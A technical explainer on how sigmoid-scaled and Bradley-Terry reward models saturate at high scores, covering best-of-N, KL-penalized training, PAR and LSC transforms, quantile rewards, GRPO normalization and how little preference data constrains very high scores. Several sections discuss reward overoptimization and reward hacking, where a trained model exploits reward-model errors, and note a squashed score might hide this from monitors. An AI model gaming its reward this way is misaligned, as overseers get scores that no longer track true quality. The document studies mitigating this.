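# Saturation of sigmoid-scaled and Bradley-Terry reward models at high scores

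## How preference-trained reward models score answers and where the ceiling comes from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. AI developers train such models on comparisons between answers, then use the scores in place of human judgment to pick the best of several answers or to train a language model to give answers that score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

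The most common kind of reward model returns a raw score, or logit, with no upper limit. A developer can pass that score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, or use it to calculate the probability that the answer would beat another answer. Either way, the result has a ceiling of 1, and the best answers cluster just below it. In the region near that ceiling, called saturation, large changes in the raw score barely change the transformed score.

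### From comparisons to scores

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. The labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). A program can also supply the label when it can check the answers. For example, a correct solution to a math problem is labeled better than an incorrect one.

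Annotators often record how much better the preferred answer is, as well as which answer they prefer. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from his course on RLHF, gives the example of an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models. Almost everyone then discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer won. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Meta used the strength as a margin in training Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. Without the strength, a single label gives no measure of how much better the winner was, so any distance between two scores has to come from how regularly one sort of answer beats another across many pairs.

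The step from wins to scores rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Each item has a positive strength s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths together:

P(A preferred to B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Reward modeling writes each strength as exp(r), where the score r may be any number at all. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

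P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 2 points more than B, A's chance of winning is 88 percent, and it is the same 88 percent whether the two scores are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

To fit the model, developers take a pretrained language model, give it a small output layer that returns one number at the end of the answer, and adjust the weights to lower the average of

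loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 when both answers get the same score. It is 0.018 when the preferred answer scores 4 points higher and 4.018 when it scores 4 points lower. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text on image generators that use the same loss, explains its effect as matching predicted win probabilities to the win rates in the data.

For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability that the model already gives to the chosen answer. Training therefore concentrates on pairs with similar scores and has little effect on pairs where the model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this pattern as implicit hard-example mining. At a gap of 8, the gradient is about 1/1,500 of its size at a tie, but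 it never reaches zero, and the loss sets no maximum score.

### Why only differences count

The formula depends only on r(A) − r(B), so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the result. The constant can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from preferences without a separate reward model, proves that for any function f of the prompt x, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) imply the same preference probabilities for every set of answers y. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison even if their scores for answers to one prompt differ by fifty points. A raw score of 7 has no meaning by itself, and comparisons within prompts give no basis for ranking answers to different prompts.

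Developers set the free constant by convention. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI shifted the reward scores so that the labelers' demonstration answers had a mean score of 0 before reinforcement learning began (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

The choice of zero point is harmless as long as later steps use only score differences, but it matters when a sigmoid is applied to single scores. If two answers have raw scores of 0 and 2, the sigmoid returns 0.5 and 0.881, a difference of 0.381. Adding 6 to both scores fits any preference data equally well, but the sigmoid then returns 0.9975 and 0.9997, a difference of 0.002. Applying a sigmoid to a raw score therefore requires choosing a zero point first. One natural choice is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Subtracting that score from the raw score gives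 the centered score, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every answer's score for that prompt.

### Three places where a sigmoid enters

The training loss of a Bradley-Terry reward model applies a sigmoid to the difference between two answers' scores. After training, the model takes one answer and returns its raw score r, without the sigmoid, so the score has no upper limit. Lambert describes this output, a single logit, as the "relative likelihood that the piece of text is chosen", which can make it sound like a probability. But a logit can be any real number. It becomes a probability, with a maximum of 1, only after someone subtracts another answer's score and applies the sigmoid.

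Other reward models have a sigmoid as their last layer. Outcome reward models, which developers use for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, learn from single answers labeled 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. In the version that Lambert treats as canonical, the network produces a logit at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, and the sigmoid converts each logit into a probability that the final answer will be correct. A simpler version averages the logits and then applies the sigmoid once. This can give a different score from averaging the probabilities, because the sigmoid flattens extremes. For example, logits of 8 and −2 average to 3, which gives a probability of 0.95, but their separate probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.12, average to 0.56.

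The ceiling of an outcome reward model represents certainty that the answer is correct. Each label applies to a single answer, so a logit of 0 means even odds that it is correct. The loss determines whether a model is an outcome reward model or a Bradley-Terry model. As Lambert points out, a model trained with the pairwise loss on pairs of correct and incorrect answers is still a Bradley-Terry model, even though its labels concern correctness.

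A developer can also apply a sigmoid to the scores of a finished Bradley-Terry model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the sigmoid of a centered score is the probability that the answer beats the reference answer, its win probability. Training methods have turned this reading into a reward, either as the win probability itself (Preference As Reward, PAR) or as its logarithm (the log-sigmoid-centered transformation, LSC). The arithmetic of the ceiling is the same wherever the centered score comes from:

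| Centered score | Win probability p | Slope p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

The slope is how much the win probability rises per point of raw score. Moving from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the win probability, while moving from 6 to 8 adds about 0.2. Saturation is gradual, with the slope falling to 7 percent of its maximum at a score of 4 and 1 percent at 6. Each of these two-point moves still multiplies the odds of winning by about 7.4. A centered score of 6 corresponds to odds of roughly 400 to 1, and a score of 8 to roughly 3,000 to 1. These figures are the model's predictions, and they match real win rates only where the model is calibrated, which is hard to check at odds of thousands to one.

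The logarithm of the win probability also has a ceiling, at 0. It is −0.018 for a centered score of 4 and −0.0003 for a score of 8. But it has no floor, and at low scores it falls by roughly one for every point lost, reaching about −8 at a centered score of −8. The win probability itself flattens at both ends, so a terrible answer and a merely bad one receive almost the same value near 0.

### Searching and training for high scores

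The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a language model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, with the provider using extra computation on a single query.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model instead. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, a cost for moving the model's distribution over answers away from that of the starting model. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, which is zero when the two are identical. With a penalty of weight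 β, the best achievable model has a simple form. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × exp(r / β)

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that this shift changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal model.

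Best-of-N also shifts the distribution of answers, and its divergence is conventionally calculated as log N − (N − 1)/N. Drawing 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 6 nats, and drawing 60,000 gives only about 10. With this measure, researchers can plot best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same axis, although reinforcement learning diverges far more for the same gain.

A reward model only approximates the judgment it learned from, so a hard enough search for high scores will find answers that it overrates. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This failure is generally called overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising under optimization while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model.

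In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI reported the first careful measurement of overoptimization. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They created 100,000 comparisons, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on them. Then they optimized against the proxies and tracked both scores. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept growing roughly in line with the square root of the divergence. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is that square root and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). They chose the curve from data up to N = 1,000, and it held up to N = 60,000. The gold score fell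 less steeply with larger proxies.

In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve quality at a given distance. Lambert writes instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance. The experiments are direct evidence against that as a general rule, though they used small models, and Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also name a larger limitation, which is that a gold model cannot reveal the errors that arise when human labels miss what people want.

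Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gold score grows about as the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons. That square root rises by only 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so extra data raises the peak slowly. Their theory implies that the permitted divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of the amount of data. They used fixed pools of 8,192 sampled answers per test prompt and trained no language model against the proxies.

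Both studies optimized raw scores, which could keep rising after true quality had stopped improving. If the researchers had plotted win probabilities against a fixed reference answer, the curve would have become nearly flat just below 1 once raw scores were high enough. It is unclear whether this flattening would lose useful information, because the score differences that a sigmoid compresses among the top answers may reflect real differences in quality or mostly the reward model's errors. When a higher raw score adds almost no reward, training might be less likely to favor answers that the model overrates, or the transformed score might only hide overoptimization from anyone monitoring it. If the sigmoid does remove useful information about the top answers, it is also unclear whether returning to raw scores would recover that information or only the errors.

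## What the formulas alone show about squashing a score

A sigmoid changes the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but not which score is higher. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a sigmoid doesn't change which answer it picks. Reinforcement learning uses their size, and the sigmoid's effect there varies greatly with the weight of the KL penalty and the choice of reference answer.

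### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N returns the same answer whether it compares raw scores, win probabilities or their logarithms, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing. Centered scores of 3, 6 and 9 become win probabilities of 0.953, 0.9975 and 0.9999, so best-of-N still picks the third answer, even if its score of 9 comes from an error in the reward model.

Rounding can break this rule. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language-model training, the largest number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁸, or 0.9961. A win probability within half of that gap, 2⁻⁹, rounds up to exactly 1. The distance from the ceiling at a centered score x is 1 − σ(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ), so ties begin where 1 + eˣ = 2⁹ = 512, at x = ln 511 ≈ 6.2. The same calculation gives the thresholds for two other formats:

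| Format | Largest number below 1 | Value of 1 + eˣ at the threshold | Centered score x |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1 − 2⁻⁸ | 2⁹ | 6.2 |
| float16 | 1 − 2⁻¹¹ | 2¹² | 8.3 |
| float32 | 1 − 2⁻²⁴ | 2²⁵ | 17.3 |

These figures assume that the program calculates the sigmoid accurately and rounds once at the end. If it also rounds the intermediate sum 1 + e⁻ˣ to the same format, ties begin at a score about 0.7 points lower, because the format's numbers just above 1 are twice as far apart as those just below.

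Some answers tie before their win probabilities round to 1. In bfloat16, every centered score between about 5.1 and 6.2 gives a probability of 0.9961, although the format can store about 35 different raw scores in that range. The logarithm of the win probability largely avoids this problem because floating-point numbers are much denser near 0 than near 1. At a centered score of 20, the logarithm is about −2 × 10⁻⁹, which float32 can store. But the program has to calculate it directly from the centered score, because the logarithm of a probability that has already rounded to 1 is 0.

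*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced PAR, averages the win probabilities against several reference answers. With one reward model, averaging keeps the order of the raw scores, because every term in the average rises with the raw score.

Squashing can change the order of answers when scores from several reward models are added. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the source of LSC, gives an example with two reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A balanced answer has a win probability of 0.9 on both, and a lopsided answer has 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Their summed raw scores are equal, since the odds multiply to 81 in both cases. The balanced answer has the higher sum of log win probabilities (−0.21 against −0.81)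 and the higher sum of win probabilities (1.8 against 1.44). If the 0.99 rises to 0.999, the lopsided answer has the higher raw sum, but the balanced answer is still higher on both squashed sums.

A sigmoid preserves the order of individual answers, but reinforcement learning maximizes an average over many answers, and a sigmoid can change which of two language models has the higher average. Suppose one model always gives answers with a centered score of 4, and another gives answers that score 0 half the time and 9 the other half. The second model has the higher mean raw score, 4.5 against 4, but the lower mean win probability, 0.75 against 0.98.

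### Training with a KL penalty

The previous section gave the best achievable model under a KL penalty. The derivation takes only a few lines and shows where the size of the reward enters. Write u for the reward that training uses, γ for the penalty weight (β above) and π₀ for the starting model. Training looks for the model q that maximizes

(mean of u under q) − γ KL(q ‖ π₀)

Define a candidate solution

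π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(u(y)/γ) / Z

where Z, the average of exp(u/γ) over the starting model's answers, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this definition for u and substituting the result into the objective turns it into

γ log Z − γ KL(q ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence in the second is zero only when q equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) adds the condition that Z is finite.

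Z is always finite when the reward has an upper limit, as both the win probability and its logarithm do. With raw scores, Z can be infinite in theory if very high scores become rare too slowly. Even a finite Z can depend on answers that nobody will ever sample. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if raw scores follow a standard normal distribution and the penalty weight is 0.1, estimating Z reasonably well takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. In that case, the best model's average score is ten standard deviations above the starting model's.

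Wang and colleagues use the formula to compare two very good answers, which beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their centered scores are 4.60 and 6.91. Training multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by exp of the reward difference divided by γ. This table gives that factor for the paper's case of γ = 1, and extends the calculation to the plain win probability and to a weaker penalty:

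| Reward | Reward difference | Factor at γ = 1 | Factor at γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 2.31 | 10.1 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Log win probability (LSC) | 0.00905 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| Win probability (PAR) | 0.00900 | 1.01 | 1.20 |

Wang and colleagues argue that a person would hardly notice the difference between two such answers, and that a learned reward model probably can't detect it reliably. They derive the log win probability from the goal of matching the distribution of the starting model's answers, given that they beat the reference. When the penalty weight γ is 1, this is the same as drawing an answer, comparing it once with the reference and keeping it only if it wins. In 1,000 comparisons, the better answer wins 999 times and the other 990 times, a ratio of 1.01. When γ is 0.05, an answer must win 20 comparisons in a row, which the better answer does 98 percent of the time and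 the other 82 percent.

Comparing rewards at the same penalty weight exaggerates the effect of squashing, because a developer can lower the weight to compensate. Wang and colleagues used smaller penalties with the transformed reward to reach the same divergence. At a weight of about 0.004, the log win probability gives the better answer the same tenfold gain that raw scores give at a weight of 1. Fu and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.005. At that weight, the win probability would give the better answer a sixfold gain if training reached the optimum.

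A smaller penalty can't change the reward for one step relative to another. These two answers are 2.31 points apart. With raw scores, rising 2.31 points from the reference's score adds exactly as much reward as rising from 4.60 to 6.91. With the log win probability, the lower step adds 66 times as much reward as the upper one, and with the win probability, 46 times as much. Squashing therefore shifts training effort from improving very good answers to improving mediocre ones at any penalty weight.

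### How far a bounded reward can raise one answer

A reward between 0 and 1 limits how much more likely any single answer can become. The exponential term is at most exp(1/γ) and Z is at least 1, so no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/γ). This limit is 2.7 at γ = 1, about 22,000 at γ = 0.1 and 485 million at γ = 0.05. At 0.005, the weight in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the limit is about 10⁸⁷, which is too high to give any practical protection.

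The limit on the whole distribution is more useful. The best model must do at least as well on the penalized objective as the starting model, so its divergence from the starting model is at most the gain in mean reward divided by γ. If the starting model wins half its comparisons with the reference, the mean win probability can rise by at most 0.5. At γ = 0.05, the divergence then can't exceed 10 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-60,000 sampling. Raw scores have no such limit because the mean score can keep rising.

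The log win probability limits only upward movement from the reference. It can change the ratio of probabilities between two answers that both match or beat the reference by a factor of at most 2^(1/γ), which is about a million at γ = 0.05. The corresponding limit for the win probability is exp(0.5/γ), or about 22,000 at the same γ. The log win probability can reduce the probability of an answer that scores below the reference by any factor.

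### Where the two transforms differ

Both transforms flatten near the top, but at low scores only the win probability does, since its logarithm has no floor. The table shows how much a better answer gains over a worse one at γ = 1 when their raw scores differ by 2 points:

| Centered scores | Raw score | Log win probability | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 and −6 | 7.39 | 7.37 | 1.002 |
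| −1 and 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.59 |
| 6 and 8 | 7.39 | 1.002 | 1.002 |

On a prompt where all the starting model's answers score far below the reference, PAR gives almost no incentive to improve them. Fu and colleagues avoid this by drawing their references from the starting model, which keeps centered scores early in training near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The missing floor has a drawback too. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and Fu and colleagues argue that extreme rewards make this prediction harder. They prove that the variance of the critic's target is at most 1/(1 − d)², where d is the discount factor, which gives later rewards slightly less weight. At d = 0.999, the value in their training runs, this bound is one million, which is too large to explain much stability. A simpler and stronger argument for their claim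 is that any quantity that stays between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, while the variance of the log win probability has no such limit.

### Replacing scores with quantiles

Quantile rewards discard the size of the raw score. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) score an answer by the fraction of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that it beats, with ties counting as half. The result is between 0 and 1 and preserves the order of the raw scores. Adding a constant to the raw scores or passing them through a sigmoid doesn't change it. Answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 30 have the same quantiles as answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 4.

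Averaging PAR over very many references drawn from the starting model gives a soft version of the same quantity, in which each comparison contributes a probability instead of a win or a loss. This average can differ sharply from the quantile. An answer that scores 0.1 above a tightly bunched set of starting answers has a quantile of 1 but an average win probability barely above 0.5. Conversely, if a tenth of the starting answers have centered scores between 6 and 8, an answer at 8 is 0.1 higher in quantile than an answer at 6 but only 0.002 higher in win probability.

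A quantile reward has a much lower cap than other rewards between 0 and 1. If ties are rare, the quantiles of the starting model's answers to any prompt are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Matrenok and colleagues use this to calculate Z exactly as γ(exp(1/γ) − 1). The top answer's probability therefore rises by a factor of about 1/γ, which is 20 at γ = 0.05, instead of 485 million. A reward can reach the higher cap only if nearly all of the starting model's answers score close to 0, but with quantiles half of them score above 0.5.

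Training on the logarithm of an answer's quantile, q, reproduces best-of-N. Best-of-N multiplies the starting model's probability of an answer by N·q^(N−1), so the top answer becomes N times as likely. Training on log q with a penalty weight of γ gives the same distribution when N = 1/γ + 1, or 21 when γ is 0.05. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which trains a model to imitate best-of-N, likewise points out that strictly increasing changes to the reward don't affect its objective.

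In practice, developers have to estimate quantiles from samples, which creates exact ties at the top. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 answers per prompt from the starting model, so any new answer that beats all of them scores 1. Two answers with true quantiles of 0.99 and 0.999 both score 1 whenever none of the 100 samples beats the weaker one, which happens 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A trained model that has moved well beyond its starting point will produce many such answers, all with the same estimated reward.

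The best transform depends on the goal. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the plain quantile is the right reward if the goal is to beat the starting model as often as possible, as judged by the reward model. If the developer will later run best-of-4 on the trained model, a reward that rises steeply near the top, such as the exponential of ten times the quantile, works better by their calculations. Best-of-4 keeps only the highest-scoring of each four answers, so improving the top of the distribution helps.

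### Saturation depends on the reference answer

Whether a raw score saturates depends on the reference it is compared with. Raw scores of 6 and 8 give win probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.9997 against a reference that scores 0, but 0.27 and 0.73 against one that scores 7. Changing only the reference increases the difference from 0.002 to 0.46, a factor of about 216. With the log win probability at γ = 1, the same change raises the better answer's advantage from a factor of 1.002 to 2.72, still less than the 7.39 it gets from raw scores.

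A reference can also be too strong. If it scores 20, both answers have win probabilities below 0.00001, and PAR barely distinguishes them. The log win probabilities are almost exactly −14 and −12, so LSC no longer dampens the difference between the raw scores. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that represents a good answer the model could produce, by default the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for that prompt. For harmlessness, they use variations of a stock refusal.

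Using several references of different strengths widens the useful range. With references at 0 and 7, the two answers get average win probabilities of 0.63 and 0.87. The average stays sensitive to score differences until an answer is well above the strongest reference. A developer could also replace the reference as the model improves, which would keep new answers on the steep part of the curve.

A stronger reference makes the training more sensitive to the difference between scores of 6 and 8, but it isn't evidence that the difference is real. Both win probabilities are computed from the same two raw scores, so any error in those scores also affects the probabilities.

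### Group normalization restores the spread

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and replaces their rewards with

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Positive values make an answer more likely and negative values make it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation undoes part of the squashing, because it gives every group the same overall spread, however small the original differences were.

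Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, propose a variant that uses only the order of the answers. The best gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest get evenly spaced values between them. A sigmoid can't affect these values unless rounding creates ties. For four excellent answers, the three methods give:

| Centered score | Win probability | Normalized raw score | Normalized win probability | GOPO value |
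|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99753 | −1.34 | −1.64 | −2 |
| 7 | 0.99909 | −0.45 | 0.05 | −0.67 |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.99988 | 1.34 | 0.91 | 2 |

Normalized sigmoid scores have the same overall spread as normalized raw scores, but different spacing. The gap between the top two answers shrinks to about a quarter of its size, while the gap between the bottom two nearly doubles. The normalized value for the answer at 7 changes sign, so training slightly encourages that answer instead of discouraging it. The log win probability gives the same normalized values as the sigmoid to two decimals.

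In exact arithmetic, higher scores barely change this pattern. For a high score x, the sigmoid is below 1 by almost exactly e⁻ˣ. Adding 10 to every score divides these gaps by about 22,000, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels that factor, so scores of 16, 17, 18 and 19 would give nearly the same normalized values as 6, 7, 8 and 9. In bfloat16, the sigmoid values of the top three answers in the table all round to 1, and their normalized values become 0.58 each, against −1.73 for the answer at 6.

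If the scores of all the answers in a group round to 1, they no longer differ, and the group provides no training signal. The same thing happens with 0-or-1 correctness rewards when the answers are all right or all wrong. *PAPO* (2026) reports that on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of samples with no signal for this reason rose from about 40 to 69 percent over training.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers per group, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Applying a sigmoid to the rewards first therefore has no effect, unless the two results round to the same number.

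Restoring the spread is harmful if the small differences are mostly noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, calls this problem "illusory advantage". Its reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and normalization turned the tiny gaps into large updates that encouraged reward hacking. The same arithmetic applies to win probabilities bunched near 1, although the paper's scores did not come from a sigmoid. Using ranks does not avoid the problem, since GOPO gives the best answer 2 and the worst −2 even when they are practically identical. Choi and colleagues defend ranks by arguing that reward models are more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is.

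Some versions of the algorithm, such as Dr.GRPO (described in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, Dr.GRPO's values would run from −0.0015 to 0.0008 for win probabilities, compared with −1.5 to 1.5 for raw scores. With win probabilities, prompts whose answers are all excellent would therefore influence training much less than prompts whose answers are close to the reference. Wang and colleagues claim this shift toward prompts with weaker answers as one of the benefits of LSC, but dividing by each group's standard deviation largely cancels it.

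### Whether a ceiling makes an optimizer indifferent

An intuitive argument for squashing is that capping the reward removes the incentive to keep raising the score. Once an answer wins 99.9 percent of its comparisons, its reward can rise by at most 0.001, so exploiting the reward model's errors should no longer be worthwhile.

GreaterWrong's *Mild optimization*, a wiki page about keeping very capable AI systems from pursuing a task to extremes, replies with the example of a system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Its utility is capped, but the system can never be certain of success, and it still ranks a 0.9999 chance above a 0.999 chance. If extra effort carries no penalty, it will go to any length to raise that chance. A sigmoid likewise approaches 1 without reaching it, so in exact arithmetic it creates no ties between answers with different raw scores.

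Squashing a score with a strictly increasing function doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects, because the ranking stays the same. It can matter under a KL penalty, which subtracts γ from the objective for each nat of divergence. If a model's mean win probability is already 0.999, the remaining 0.001 of reward can justify at most 0.001/γ nats of further divergence. At γ = 0.05 that is 0.02 nats, too little to change the model much, but at γ = 0.0001 it is 10 nats. As the penalty approaches zero, the optimal model concentrates on the answer with the highest raw score under any strictly increasing reward. Matrenok and colleagues prove a related result for quantiles, in which the choice of increasing function stops affecting the optimal model once the penalty is small enough.

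If every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0, all correct answers tie exactly, and without a KL penalty any model that gives only correct answers is optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the penalty makes a single model optimal. The reweighting formula implies that answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. A sigmoid with a substantial penalty nearly preserves these relative probabilities among answers scored near the ceiling.

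A quantilizer, which the GreaterWrong page also discusses, is designed to create this indifference. It chooses at random from, say, the top 1 percent of options in its starting distribution, so every option in that group becomes 100 times as likely, no matter how high its score is.

Squashing the score limits the damage when the reward model mistakes a good answer for a superb one, but it does far less when the model mistakes a bad answer for a good one, because that error crosses the steep part of the sigmoid. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer by 10 points and the penalty weight is 0.05. If the centered score should be 4 but is 14, the win probability rises from 0.982 to almost 1, and PAR makes the answer only 1.4 times as likely, relative to other answers, as it should be. If the score should be −2 but is 8, the win probability rises from 0.12 to 0.9997, and PAR makes the answer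 44 million times as likely, relative to other answers, as it should be.

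## What preference data can establish about a very high raw score

Taking the logarithm of p/(1 − p) inverts the sigmoid and recovers the centered score from a win probability p, apart from rounding. But the recovered score contains information about the answers only if the preference data determined its size. For very high scores, the data barely constrains the size, and the training settings largely determine it instead.

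### How much a lopsided comparison adds

The loss gradient on a pair, which has size 1 − p when an answer with predicted win probability p wins, has size p and the opposite direction when that answer loses. At p = 0.999, a single loss therefore cancels 999 wins. The average squared gradient is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The Fisher information that one comparison provides about the score gap equals the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid therefore flattens score differences in the same range where comparisons with the reference answer provide little evidence about them.

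After n comparisons of the same two answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). This table shows how many comparisons it takes to bring the standard error down to 0.2 points:

| Score gap | Win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 240 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 75,000 |

Telling two win rates apart is similarly expensive near the ceiling. Suppose a test should have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of comparisons needed at each rate is about

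n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a win rate of 0.99 from 0.999 takes about 1,050 comparisons per rate, while distinguishing 0.5 from 0.91 takes about 16, although the gap in raw score is 2.31 points in both cases. In 1,050 comparisons, the weaker answer would lose about ten times and the stronger one about once, and the formula is only approximate with so few losses.

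An unbroken run of wins gives a lower limit on the score gap but no upper limit. If an answer wins 100 comparisons out of 100, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the gap is about 3.5. Showing that the gap is at least 8 with the same confidence would take about 8,900 straight wins. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, so a reward model has to pool evidence from many pairs with similar representations in the model.

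### Answers that always win

If one answer wins every comparison with another, the loss −log σ(d) keeps falling as the gap d between their scores grows. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, and the fitted win probability is exactly 1. Butler and Whelan call this a drawback of the model in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

A Bradley–Terry model has a finite fit only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other (Hunter, 2004, *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*). If group A won every comparison with group B, doubling the strengths of everything in A would make the data more probable, and so would each further doubling. If nobody compared the two groups, the data gives no basis for ranking one against the other. Ford gave this condition in 1957, in *Solution of a Ranking Problem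 from Binary Comparisons*. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits both Ford and Ernst Zermelo, who published the model's formula in 1929, before Bradley and Terry, with proving that the condition is necessary and sufficient.

Whether a dataset meets this condition depends partly on luck. When two answers are 8 points apart, 1,000 comparisons have about a 72 percent chance of containing no upset, in which case the fitted gap is infinite. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a bound for larger sets of answers. With n answers and at least L comparisons for each compared pair, the chance that some pair has only one winner is at most n(n − 1)σ(Δ)^L, where Δ is the largest true gap. For four answers, keeping this bound under 5 percent takes 44 comparisons per pair if the largest gap is 2,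 and about 16,300 if it is 8.

Reward-model data often fails Ford's condition on individual prompts, because a prompt with two answers and one label has only one winner. Scores can still stay finite because one network scores all the prompts, so a change that widens one gap may reverse another. But if the network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair. If it ranks some pairs incorrectly, the loss is lowest at a finite scale. For example, if a network ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly and all its gaps are the same size, a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, minimizes the loss.

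### How training settings fix the size

When a pair has only one label, the fitted score gap d depends heavily on the training settings. If a developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)d² to the loss, the gap that minimizes the loss is 3.4 at λ = 0.01, 5.2 at λ = 0.001 and 7.2 at λ = 0.0001. The fitted win probability therefore ranges from 0.97 to 0.9993 for the same label.

Stopping time has a similar effect when there is no penalty. If training widens the gap at a rate of 1 − σ(d), the gap reaches 4 after 58 units of time and 8 after about 3,000. A score of 8 instead of 4 could therefore result solely from training about fifty times as long.

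Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is infinite. The best language model trained on such scores then never gives the losing answer, however heavy the KL penalty. Small samples make this worse. An answer that really wins 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of winning its first three comparisons, and if it does, the fitted model treats it as unbeatable.

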